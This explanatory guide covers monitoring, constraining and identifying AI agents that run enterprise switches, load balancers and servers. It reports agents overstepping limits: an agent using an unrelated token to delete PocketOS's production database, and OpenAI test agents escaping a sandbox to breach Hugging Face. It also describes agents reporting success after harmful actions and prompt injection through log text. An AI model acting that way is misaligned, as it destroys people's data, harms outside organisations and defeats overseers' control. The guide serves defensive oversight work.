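# Monitoring AI agents that operate enterprise networks and servers

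## How AI agents operate switches, load balancers and servers

An AI agent for network and server operations is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that pursues a goal by calling tools repeatedly. It reads the state of switches, load balancers and servers, picks the next command and issues it. Vendors market the practice as "agentic NetOps" (network operations) or "AgenticOps". Administrators have automated this kind of work with scripts for decades, but an agent chooses each step itself. Monitoring an agent requires knowing how it reaches a device, because each route leaves different evidence and offers different places to stop a bad command.

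### The equipment and an example site

A switch connects the machines in a building or data centre and forwards data between its ports. A VLAN (virtual local area network) is a numbered partition of that network, whose members can reach machines outside it only through a router or firewall. A trunk port is a switch port that carries several VLANs over one cable, and its configuration lists the VLANs it lets through. A load balancer spreads users' requests across a group of servers called its pool. A virtual machine is a server implemented in software, with its own operating system. A hypervisor runs many virtual machines on one physical server, called the host. The host usually connects to a trunk port because its virtual machines belong to different VLANs, so one wrong line in that port's configuration can cut off all of them.

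An invented company, the example site, has 48 switches, two load balancers, 300 virtual machines and one maintenance agent. The agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day, a tool call being one request by the agent to run a command or use a programming interface. Most calls only read. About one in seventeen, 120 a day, changes something. The agent runs a maintenance job every night, and one night the job covers web-07, a web server that runs as a virtual machine on a host called hv-03. The cable from hv-03 goes to port 12 of switch sw-17. The job contains six changes:

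1. Take web-07 out of the load balancer pool, so that users' requests go to the other web servers.
2. Take a snapshot of web-07, a saved state to return to if the patch goes wrong.
3. Install the pending patches.
4. Reboot web-07.
5. Add VLAN 210 to the list on port 12 of sw-17, for a new virtual machine that will share the host.
6. Return web-07 to the pool.

None of these tasks is hard, but the switch command is the main concern because, on many Cisco switches, leaving out the word "add" replaces the port's existing VLAN list with VLAN 210 instead of adding VLAN 210 to it.

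### The agent loop

The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Agentic AI for Networkers*, a Cisco conference session (Brockners, 2026), illustrates this with a tool that returns the time. The prompt includes the tool's name, get_current_time, and the exact line of text the model must output to use it. When a user asks the time, the model outputs that line. The harness detects it, runs the function and sends the result, 08:00:00, back to the model with the conversation so far. The model then answers that it is 8am. The same mechanism works with a tool that operates a switch.

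*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and their parameters, some facts about the environment, and the goal, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. In the web-07 job, the call might request the current members of the load balancer pool. The harness runs the call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. Now that the prompt includes the pool's members, the model requests the removal of web-07. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message, such as a note that web-07 is back in service.

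The prompt is therefore the only thing that connects one step with the next. Switch replies and server log lines go into the same prompt as the operator's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. The prompt also keeps growing, and every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can process at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of which holds encrypted content that the operator cannot read. By the time web-07 goes back into the pool, the model may be working from a condensed version of what happened at midnight, and a copy of the last prompt would not show the original history.

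### The routes to a device

A management interface is any channel for configuring or querying a device, such as a command line or a web API (an interface that software uses over web protocols). Most devices have several, and an agent may use more than one in a single job.

| Management interface | What passes over it | Possible use at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Command line over SSH | Typed commands and text replies, inside an encrypted login session | Add VLAN 210 on sw-17 |
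| NETCONF and RESTCONF | Structured configuration data, over SSH (NETCONF) or HTTPS (RESTCONF) | Read the VLAN list of port 12 as data |
| gNMI | Structured data, with the option of a continuous stream of updates from the switch | Watch traffic on port 12 after the change |
| Load balancer API | Web requests that list, disable or enable pool members | Remove and return web-07 |
| Server shell | Any command that the login account may run on the operating system | Patch and reboot web-07 |
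| Hypervisor API | Requests to create, snapshot, start, stop or move virtual machines | Take the snapshot |
| Central controller | Requests to one system, which then configures many devices | Roll out VLAN 210 to a group of switches |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) server | Tool calls in a common format, which the server translates for any interface above | Offer the agent a tool named "add VLAN to port" |

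These routes differ considerably in how much an agent can do through them. A load balancer API only lets the agent operate the load balancer, while a shell lets it do anything the shell's account is permitted to do. One call to a controller can affect dozens of switches, and the switches' own logs will then typically show the controller's account instead of the agent's.

The command line works on almost every device, but its commands differ by vendor. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a rule that steers traffic onto links marked red and away from links marked blue. Juniper's system uses the words "include" and "exclude" and treats several included colours as alternatives, while Cisco's IOS uses numeric bit masks and requires all the conditions at once. An agent that applies one vendor's logic to the other's device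 can therefore write a command that the device accepts but that does not do what the agent intended. In Lin and colleagues' prototype, the model writes YANG, a vendor-neutral language for describing configuration data that NETCONF and RESTCONF also use, and conventional software would translate the result for each vendor. Software can check this data for missing fields, wrong types and out-of-range values before it reaches a device, but cannot detect from the format alone that a valid VLAN number is the wrong one. The number of settings is also a difficulty. Lin and colleagues count more than 150 on a simple switch, so the example site's 48 switches would have more than 7,000.

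MCP is becoming the usual way to connect agents to tools of any kind. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Brockners notes that *m* applications and *n* tools need *m × n* separate integrations without a common format, but only *m + n* with one. Three agents and four kinds of equipment would therefore need seven integrations instead of twelve. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the client, which is part of the harness, requests a list of tools from a server, the model selects one, and the client sends the call. The current version dates from 28 July 2026 and has no sessions. In the sample request on the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog, each call includes the protocol version, the tool's name and the client's name. The client supplies its own name, so that field helps to sort a log but doesn't prove the client's identity.

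Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits file and network access. Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. If the example site puts an MCP server in front of its switches, the restrictions belong in that server or on the switches themselves. An MCP server can also change its list of tools during a conversation, so the tools available to an agent may differ from the ones somebody reviewed earlier.

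### How an agent differs from a script and from an administrator

A script for the web-07 job would list its steps, so a colleague could read it beforehand and know what it would do. If the snapshot failed because the storage was full, the script would stop with an error or, if carelessly written, continue without a snapshot. A reader could foresee either outcome. An agent receives the same error as text in its prompt and may respond by deleting old snapshots to make room. That might be the right thing to do, but nobody wrote or approved that step. Cisco's *What is agentic operations (AgenticOps)?* advertises this property, contrasting "non-deterministic reasoning" with older systems that give the same response every time. It is a drawback for the person who has to sign off the work, because approving the goal no longer means approving the commands.

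AI agents differ from human administrators mostly in pace. Two thousand calls a day is one every 43 seconds around the clock, and 120 changes a day is one every twelve minutes, including the hours when nobody is at a desk. An administrator who mistypes a command on one switch has a fair chance of noticing before the tenth, whereas an agent can repeat the mistake on all ten before anyone has read the first alarm. Agents are consistent at dull work because they don't tire and skip checks late at night, but a flaw in the model or the prompt will tend to recur wherever the same situation does. Colleagues can also ask an administrator what she intended, while an agent's answer to that question is more generated text that needs checking against the records.

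### What companies use in late 2026

Vendors describe their products as having quite different levels of independence. Brockners sorts Cisco's into three levels. In "assist", an engineer asks and the software answers. In "augment", the agent chooses and runs multi-step procedures, with people involved along the way. In "offload", which the session illustrates with a prototype, a group of agents works from problem to solution. AI Canvas, Cisco's shared workspace for engineers and agents, connects through MCP servers to the company's Meraki, ThousandEyes and Splunk products and to the ServiceNow ticketing system. In Cisco's example of a slow branch office, agents trace the fault to a misconfigured router and propose a fix, an engineer approves it, and an agent applies it. For servers, Brockners reports that Outshift, a Cisco unit, runs more than 20 agents for its own platform engineers, on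 tasks that include creating cloud virtual machines.

Estimates of how many companies use AI agents to operate their networks depend heavily on who asks and what counts as an agent. In *State of AI for Networking 2026*, a survey of 200 technology executives by the switch maker Extreme Networks, 79% reported having deployed AI agents. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), with 1,396 respondents, reports that 51% of organisations that already use AI have agentic AI in production for network operations, though it later omits the qualifier about already using AI. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma SD-WAN Is Transforming Network Operations with Agentic AI* (2026) quotes a forecast by the analyst firm Gartner that the use of agentic NetOps "with minimal human involvement" will rise from nearly 0% in 2025 to 50% by 2030. The three figures may well be compatible, because an agent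 that sorts alerts and drafts a fix for an engineer would probably count for Extreme and Cisco but would not count for Gartner.

*AI-Driven NetOps* (McGillicuddy, 2026), by an analyst at Enterprise Management Associates, is the closest to an independent survey. It covered 458 IT professionals in North America and Europe in November 2025. Gigamon, which sells network-visibility products, hosts the report, and the cover has the words "Prepared for", so a vendor probably funded this survey too. Of the respondents, 59% used AI features from their network vendors in daily operations, a category much wider than agents. When asked what they wanted, 47.6% chose extensive automated action without human involvement, and 50% chose it for low-risk operations only. Change and configuration management came eighth among nine engineering tasks that respondents wanted AI to improve, and an architect at a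 large retailer called configuration changes by AI "a big no-no". Among IT executives, 85.5% believed that their staff used the vendors' AI features all the time, compared with 71.9% of engineers and architects. This gap is a reason to discount Extreme's 79%, which comes only from executives.

A fair guess from this evidence is that many large companies have agents that read and recommend, fewer have agents that change a configuration once an engineer approves, and very few let agents make such changes unattended. The surveys' published figures don't include the number of changes agents make.

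In July 2026 the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published *AI + Network Control*, a white paper by one of its instructors. In it, Bromiley (2026) argues that companies must develop governance, visibility and control to catch up with the agents they deploy. The text of SANS's page for the paper does not name its sponsor, but the technology outlet ITWeb identifies it as AlgoSec, which sells software for managing network security policy. The paper's adoption figures come from other sources. The most relevant is from McKinsey's 2025 survey, which found that 23% of organisations were scaling at least one agentic system somewhere in the business, though not necessarily to operate network equipment.

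### Four jobs that "monitoring" covers

According to ITWeb, the SANS paper treats governance, visibility and control as a single operating system and argues that visibility without a means of enforcement is only observation. The argument is sound, but an operator still has to build the parts separately, and the word "monitoring" often obscures the differences between four of them. The VLAN change on port 12 shows how those four differ.

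Observing the agent means watching its actions while there is still time to intervene. For example, an alarm sounds within seconds if port 12 loses VLANs that it carried a minute earlier. Logging means recording each command, its time, the account that issued it and the switch's reply, so that someone can consult the record later. Logging does not prevent outages. Constraining means making an action impossible, or conditional on approval, before it happens, for instance by configuring sw-17 to reject any command from the agent's account that would replace a VLAN list. The guardrails that ITWeb lists are mostly constraints: narrow authority, dry runs, approval for riskier changes and continuous checks against policy, with a rollback path in case they fail. Auditing means that someone other than the agent's operators checks afterwards whether the change on port 12 matched an approval, whether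 the switch rejects the commands it should, and whether the alarm would have sounded.

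## Decide which actions count as unwanted

Monitoring compares what an agent did with what it should have done, so somebody first has to write down what the agent should do. The engineers who answer alarms at night need this document most, because they may have only minutes to decide whether to stop an agent that appears to be doing its job. The document can be short, with one line for each unwanted action that gives the device, the harm, whether the action is reversible, and the response.

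An action is unwanted if it falls outside the agent's task, permissions or approval, or if it stays within all three but still causes harm. The definition leaves out the cause because the immediate response doesn't depend on it. If port 12 at the example site loses its VLANs, the engineer on call has to restore them whether the agent made a mistake or somebody tricked it. The company needs to consider the cause the next day, when it decides what to repair.

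### Four causes

The simplest cause of an unwanted action is a mistake. The agent attempts the assigned job but picks the wrong device, leaves a word out of a command or misjudges what a correct command will do. The usual remedy is a better tool or a check before the change.

An agent can also do things it wasn't asked to do to finish its task, such as deleting old snapshots when storage is full. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark of workplace tasks in which agents often delivered a correct result but also took an unauthorised action. Telling the agent not to do such things is a weak remedy, partly because the harness can lose the instruction when it condenses a long conversation. In one test the paper cites, condensing preserved only 17% of the user's restrictions on average.

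In prompt injection, the unwanted action comes from whoever planted the text. Logs and alerts are one possible channel because they often repeat text from outsiders, and false entries can mislead an operations agent into harming the systems it maintains. The defence is to filter this data before it reaches the model. Most of a log line comes from the operator's own software in a fixed format, so the filter can keep those parts and mask text that an outsider could have written. Shah and Kathrotia report that, in an experiment, a filter based on the data's structure blocked such attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance.

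The remaining cause is misuse by a person, either an insider or someone who has stolen credentials. An insider who is allowed to file maintenance tickets can ask the agent for something improper, and the harness then records what looks like an ordinary request followed by ordinary tool calls. A thief who copies the agent's password or key can send commands directly to the switch under the agent's name, so the harness has no matching tool calls.

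Each cause requires a different response. After a mistake, the company fixes the tool or the prompt. If an agent went beyond its task, the company narrows what the agent can do. After a prompt injection, it searches for the planted text and for any other agent that has read it. After a theft, it issues new credentials and opens a security investigation.

### Why mistakes and overreach look normal in a log

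Security software mostly looks for signs of an intruder, such as failed logins, unfamiliar accounts or connections from strange addresses. An intruder may well produce one of these signs, although a careful one will try not to. An agent that makes a mistake or exceeds its task usually produces none of them, because it logs in from its usual address, under its own account, during its maintenance window, and issues commands the device accepts.

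The agent's own report may not help either. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber describes agents that delete data, change a configuration or bypass a control, and sometimes then report that everything went fine. Such a report isn't necessarily deceptive. If the agent's goal was to patch web-07 and the patch is in place, the task did go fine, judged only by the agent's prompt.

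### The trunk mistake

The example site's recurring error, the missing "add", shows how little an unwanted action can differ from a wanted one in a log. Before the job, port 12 of sw-17 allows VLANs 10, 20, 30 and 40. VLAN 10 carries the management traffic of the host hv-03, and the other three carry the traffic of its 15 virtual machines, including web-07. The job requires the port to allow VLAN 210 as well.

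| Command on port 12 | VLANs the port allows afterwards |
|---|---|
| `switchport trunk allowed vlan add 210` | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 210 |
| `switchport trunk allowed vlan 210` | 210 only |

The switch typically accepts the shorter command without a warning because engineers also have legitimate uses for it, such as setting up a new port or deliberately narrowing an old one.

All 15 virtual machines on hv-03 lose their network connection at once, and the host stops answering its management system. The port stays up, so an alarm for failed links does not sound. As its last step, the agent tells the load balancer to return web-07 to the pool. The load balancer accepts the request because it is valid, but then gets no response from web-07. Unless the agent reads the pool's state again, it will finish by reporting that web-07 is back in service. The website keeps working because web servers on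 other hosts take the traffic, so the first complaint may come from a department whose file server ran on hv-03.

An engineer who reads the switch's log the next morning sees a successful login from the agent's account, the right switch and port, and the VLAN number from the ticket. The command was valid and part of the task. To catch the error, the engineer would have to notice a missing word in one of the 120 changes the agent makes each day.

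The list of unwanted actions should describe effects rather than commands. On a Cisco switch, `switchport trunk allowed vlan` without the keyword `add` overwrites the port's VLAN list. A rule against that command would block legitimate work on new ports and miss other ways of causing the same outage. The agent could use the keyword `remove`, replace the port's configuration through NETCONF, or send a faulty template to a central controller. The rule "A trunk port loses a VLAN that the ticket does not name" covers all of these. To apply it, monitoring software needs the port's VLAN list from before and after the change, and the contents of the ticket.

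### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software manages reservations for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database. Most of the details come from the founder, who published his account on X while the data was still missing.

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token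 for adding and removing web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes.

The agent then deleted the volume, which held the production database, with a single API call. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume, so these disappeared too, and the newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old. The next morning, customers came to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

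*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, confirms the central facts. The agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and the API accepted the request as it would have accepted one from an automated build script. Crane claims that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and says that this one had the widest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

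The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the model generated the text after the deletion. Railway's records can show that the agent made the call, but not why. *It took 9 seconds* (2026), an early press report in Business Today, attributes the deletion partly to a misread command to "clean up unused resources", a detail that does not appear in Crane's post.

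Reports of the recovery also differ. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell the founder whether it could retrieve the data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months, but its article does not mention Railway's later recovery and closely follows the founder's first account, so it probably describes the situation before 27 April. The later statements are more convincing because the customer and provider agree, although the founder did not say in his short message whether every record was recovered.

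The case combines two of the four causes. The agent went beyond its task when it decided to delete a volume, and it misidentified the environment the volume belonged to. The case also shows that the same deletion can be reversible through one interface and permanent through another. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. A company's list should record whether each action can be undone through each interface its agent can use, because the agent may use one that doesn't allow it.

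No engineer could have stepped in during those nine seconds. Before the deletion, however, the agent used a token that nobody had issued for the task, and a company can list that as a separate unwanted action. Stopping the deletion would have required narrower permissions or a delay built into the API.

### Who noticed, from which record, and how late

The founder of PocketOS noticed the data loss quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. He does not say in his post what alerted him. The data had vanished from a live system, so people would have found out soon anyway. Other incidents took longer to surface, or left outsiders unable to tell what had happened.

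In autumn 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* because the finished edit had disappeared from a production server. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent deleted the season. TV4 investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", not AI. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the raw footage survived but the backup system failed, so hundreds of people have to edit the season again.

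Neither report identifies who discovered the loss, how long that took or which record shows what deleted the files. "The human factor" could mean that a person deleted them or gave an agent access it should not have had. A server log that listed the agent under its own account would help settle this. Until someone publishes such evidence, the case shows why working backups matter but is weak evidence for any claim about AI agents.

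The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is much better documented. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents found a way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for material that would help them with the test. These were a laboratory's agents entering another organisation's systems with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a company's maintenance agent will misbehave. It is more useful as evidence on detection, because both organisations had logs and they noticed at different times.

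Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an automated system with detecting the intrusion. The system uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise, and it flagged the intrusion by correlating several signals, none of which revealed it alone. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, three days after it ended. Its investigators then combined logs that the agents had left on an outside code sandbox with records from the company's own servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the investigators describe recovering about 17,600 actions, the earliest from 9 July.

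OpenAI received the first alarm long before it identified its own agents' part in the incident. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about a port sweep, an attempt to find open services across many machines. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a software-package server, and responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked credentials and let the tests resume on 7 July, but the agents found another way out the next day.

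OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began and 22 days after the first alert. It did not immediately connect this activity to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some exposed credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

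Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The security entrepreneur Zack Korman told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". That is slightly overstated, because OpenAI's tools caught the port sweep and its responders correctly identified the cause. The responders then had to judge whether a hacking agent that scans the network is doing its job or exceeding it. A written rule to stop the run if an agent scans machines outside its test would have settled that question in advance.

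In the Australian case, ITPro reports that an OpenAI agent hacked a national healthcare database while conducting research. The incident came to light in September. Like the Hugging Face intrusion, it involved a laboratory's agent inside someone else's system, but it is harder to use because the article does not explain who noticed, from which record or how long after the event. It is still a reason for a company to list connections to outside systems as a separate item, because the victim may be an organisation that cannot see the company's logs and does not know whose agent it is.

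### How common are incidents?

IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that 65% of enterprises in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had experienced at least one agent-related incident, with consequences that included data exposure, operational disruption and financial losses. The article doesn't give the survey's sample, its sponsor, the period it covered or its definition of an incident, and it misdates the PocketOS deletion to May.

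Without those details, the figure supports little more than the claim that many companies believe they have had an incident. It does not show how many incidents involved servers or network equipment, or how many an agent caused through its own mistake. A company that counts every VLAN error will report far more incidents than one that counts only outages, even if their agents behave identically. Two teams at the example site would have the same problem if they kept different lists.

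### Writing the list

A practical way to start is to take a routine job and consider, at each step, what would happen if the agent acted on the wrong target, did the step badly or skipped it. For the load balancer step in the web-07 job, this identifies three unwanted actions: taking the wrong server out of the pool, taking out too many servers, and failing to put web-07 back.

Skipped steps are easy to overlook because they leave no line in the log. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety benchmark in which coding agents failed to take required actions more often than they took forbidden ones. At the example site, the command to patch web-07 is normal in itself, but it is unwanted when there is no earlier snapshot.

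Some dangerous actions aren't part of any job, such as using someone else's credentials, turning off logging and contacting systems outside the company. The company has to add these to the list separately. Each entry should describe something that a device or the harness can record, such as "the agent deletes a snapshot", because an alarm can't measure a vague entry like "the agent behaves irresponsibly".

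The response to an unwanted action should depend on the harm and the chance of reversing it. In the table below, "refuse" means the device, or software in front of it, rejects the action before it takes effect. "Suspend" means the agent loses its access until a person restores it. "Review" means an engineer looks at the case on the next working day. Refusal is the safest response to actions that would cause permanent damage, but it works only where the company can configure it, so those actions also need an alarm.

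| Unwanted action | Device | Harm | Reversible? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a VLAN that the ticket does not name from a trunk port | Switch | Virtual machines on that VLAN lose their connection | Yes, if the old list is on record | Alarm, restore the list, suspend |
| Changes a port or switch outside the ticket | Switch | Possible outage in an unrelated area | Usually | Alarm, suspend, compare with the ticket |
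| Repeats one change on more devices than the job names | Switch or controller | One error spreads across the network | Usually, but slowly | Refuse further changes, suspend |
| Takes out the wrong server, or leaves the pool below its minimum size | Load balancer | Slow or failed service for users | Yes, though failed requests are lost | Refuse, alarm |
| Leaves web-07 out of the pool when the job ends | Load balancer | Less capacity at the next busy period | Yes | Return web-07 after a health check, review |
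| Patches a server without a completed snapshot | Server | No saved state if the patch fails | No, once the patch is in place | Refuse; otherwise halt the job before the reboot |
| Reboots a server that is still in the pool | Server | Users lose their sessions | Service returns, sessions do not | Alarm, check the service, review |
| Deletes a snapshot or backup | Hypervisor or backup system | The company loses a way to recover | No, unless a delay or second copy exists | Refuse without a person's approval |
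| Deletes a virtual machine or its disk | Hypervisor | Loss of a service and its data | Only from a separate backup | Refuse, suspend, begin recovery |
| Uses a credential that nobody issued for the task | Any | The agent gains powers that nobody meant it to have | Replacing the credential prevents reuse only | Suspend, replace the credential, search for its other uses |
| Turns off logging, or changes user accounts | Any | Later actions leave no reliable record | The setting is, the missing records are not | Refuse, suspend, treat as a security incident |
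| Scans the network, or connects to an outside system that the job does not name | Server | Data leaves the company, or another organisation suffers harm | No | Block the connection, suspend, contact the other organisation |

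## Give each agent its own identity

Most of the responses in that table depend on knowing which agent acted. If an agent shares an account with four other users, an engineer can't suspend the agent without locking them out too. Nor can the engineer compare a change with its ticket if the switch recorded it under another name. Each agent therefore needs its own principal, the identity a device uses to authenticate the agent and log its actions. The company has to find out which agents it has before issuing any principals.

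### The inventory

Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) says that a company already has an ungoverned agent if its security team can't tell which agents exist, who owns each one, what it is for, which systems it can reach and when it should be retired. An investigator will also want to know the model and the harness version, because a change in either can suddenly alter the agent's behaviour. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The workshop's report also stresses detailed records of models, agents, identities and outside suppliers.

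The example site's entry for its maintenance agent could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | `agt-maint-01` |
| Owner | Head of network operations, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Nightly maintenance from approved tickets |
| Who may give it tasks | The ticketing system only |
| Model | Provider and exact version |
| Harness | Version number, plus a fingerprint of its standing instructions and tool list |
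| Runs on | Server ops-02 |
| Can reach | 48 switches, two load balancers and 300 virtual machines, with the interface for each |
| Credentials | Type, issuer and maximum lifetime of each |
| Next review | Date on which the agent loses access unless the owner renews it |

The model's general name may not be precise enough, because providers sometimes redirect it to a newer version. Old entries should stay on file. If the trunk mistake first appears on a Wednesday and the harness moved to a new version on Tuesday, an engineer with both entries can quickly see the connection.

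### Finding agents that nobody registered

An inventory that relies on people to register their agents will miss some, typically the ones an engineer set up to save time. An engineer at the example site might run a coding agent on a laptop and let it log in to the switches with his own password.

The search should start with credentials, because any agent that changes a device has to log in. The company lists every account, key and token that its devices accepted in the past 90 days and looks for an owner for each. The engineer's account will pass this check, since he is a real employee, but it may show odd activity, such as logins at 3am or dozens of commands a few seconds apart. A script produces the same pattern, so someone still has to ask him whether he is running an agent. The company can also check its accounts with model providers, because each harness that uses a hosted model needs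 a key.

Software that manages laptops and servers can list running processes, and a search for known harnesses, MCP servers and their configuration files will probably find the coding agent. A home-made harness is easier to miss because it may appear only as a generic Python process. Network traffic can help find it, since a machine that contacts a model provider, then a switch, then the provider again is quite likely to be running an agent loop. This method fails if the model runs on the same machine. An agent that a vendor runs in its own cloud won't show up in the site's processes or traffic, so its login or API token may be the only local evidence.

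An unregistered agent deserves the same caution as an intruder until an owner comes forward. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ says that an outside attacker working through an agent may look much like a company's own agent pushing against its guardrails.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and refusing any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The comparison can also reveal entries with no running agent, which often mean that a forgotten credential still works.

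### How a shared account destroys attribution

Suppose that four engineers, a backup script and the agent all log in to the switches as `netadmin`. After the trunk mistake, the log of sw-17 contains this line:

```
Oct 14 00:42:16 sw-17 %PARSER-5-CFGLOG_LOGGEDCMD: User:netadmin logged command:switchport trunk allowed vlan 210
```

If the agent has its own principal, the same command leaves a different name:

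```
Oct 14 00:42:16 sw-17 %PARSER-5-CFGLOG_LOGGEDCMD: User:agt-maint-01 logged command:switchport trunk allowed vlan 210
```

Based on the first line alone, the command could have come from any of six sources, or seven if someone has stolen the password. The login's source address may narrow this down, unless everyone reaches the switches through the same intermediate server. The harness's records also help if they contain a matching tool call at 00:42. If they don't, the command could have come from any of the other sources.

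A borrowed administrator login is worse, because the log then attributes the agent's actions to the administrator. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that a log entry under an employee's account doesn't show whether the employee acted, an agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The engineer with the coding agent could truthfully deny a change logged under his name, or falsely blame the agent for a change he made himself. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* makes the same objection to running agents under a user's local account.

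The name `agt-maint-01` proves only that someone used the agent's credential, so it is no more reliable than the protection of that credential.

### Issuing the identity

The administrator first creates the principal in the company's directory, marks it as non-human and links it to the inventory entry. The machine that runs the harness then generates a key pair. The private key stays secret, and others use the public key to check signatures made with the private key. In a signed certificate, an issuer that the devices trust confirms that this public key belongs to `agt-maint-01`.

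The private key should never enter the prompt, where the harness might log it or a prompt injection might get the model to repeat it. Keeping it in an ordinary file isn't much better if the agent has a shell on the same machine. A separate process, running under an account whose files the agent can't read, can hold the key and sign login requests for the harness.

Many quick deployments skip all this and give the agent a permanent API key. NIST objects that such a key doesn't verify who is using it, usually grants broad permissions, and often ends up unprotected in configuration files and logs. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its token in such a file. Giving credentials a short lifetime limits the damage if they are stolen. If a company changes a password every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, it will work for another 45 days on average, compared with 30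 minutes for a certificate that lasts one hour. This advantage disappears if the thief can also request new certificates, so the company must protect the harness's access to the issuer most carefully.

SSH certificates suit the server shell and switches that support them. For the web-07 job, the issuer could sign a certificate that permits login as `agt-maint-01` only from ops-02's address and only between 00:30 and 01:30. OpenSSH, the usual SSH software on Linux servers, checks the time only at login, so an open session continues after 01:30. Anyone who wants to stop the agent has to close that session separately.

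SPIFFE, a framework for giving identities to running software, covers an earlier step, in which the harness proves its identity to the issuer without a stored password. SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, can check the account a process runs under and the fingerprint of its program file before issuing a short-lived identity. If the company registers the fingerprint of each approved harness version, a modified harness gets no identity until someone registers its fingerprint. The check doesn't cover a model that runs at an outside provider.

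OAuth tokens suit web APIs and MCP servers. OAuth is a standard for granting one program limited access to another, and its token exchange extension lets a token name both a person and the agent acting for that person. A token for the load balancer could contain these fields:

```
{ "sub": "m.osei", "act": { "sub": "agt-maint-01" }, "aud": "lb-1", "exp": 1791941400 }
```

The person is M. Osei, who approved the ticket. The "act" field names the agent, "aud" limits the token to one load balancer, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970, which here is 01:30 UTC on 14 October 2026. If the load balancer can't read this kind of token, an MCP server or gateway in front of it has to read it instead.

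A case in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance shows why a token should name both the agent and the person making the request. An insider outside the IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. If the token also names the requester, the server can refuse because that person has no right to delete logs. No one is logged in to request a nightly job, so the issuer has to either take the person's name from the approved ticket or issue the token to the agent alone and rely on the ticket number to identify the approver.

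Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. NIST recommends DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession), which ties a token to a private key, so a thief needs the key as well. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

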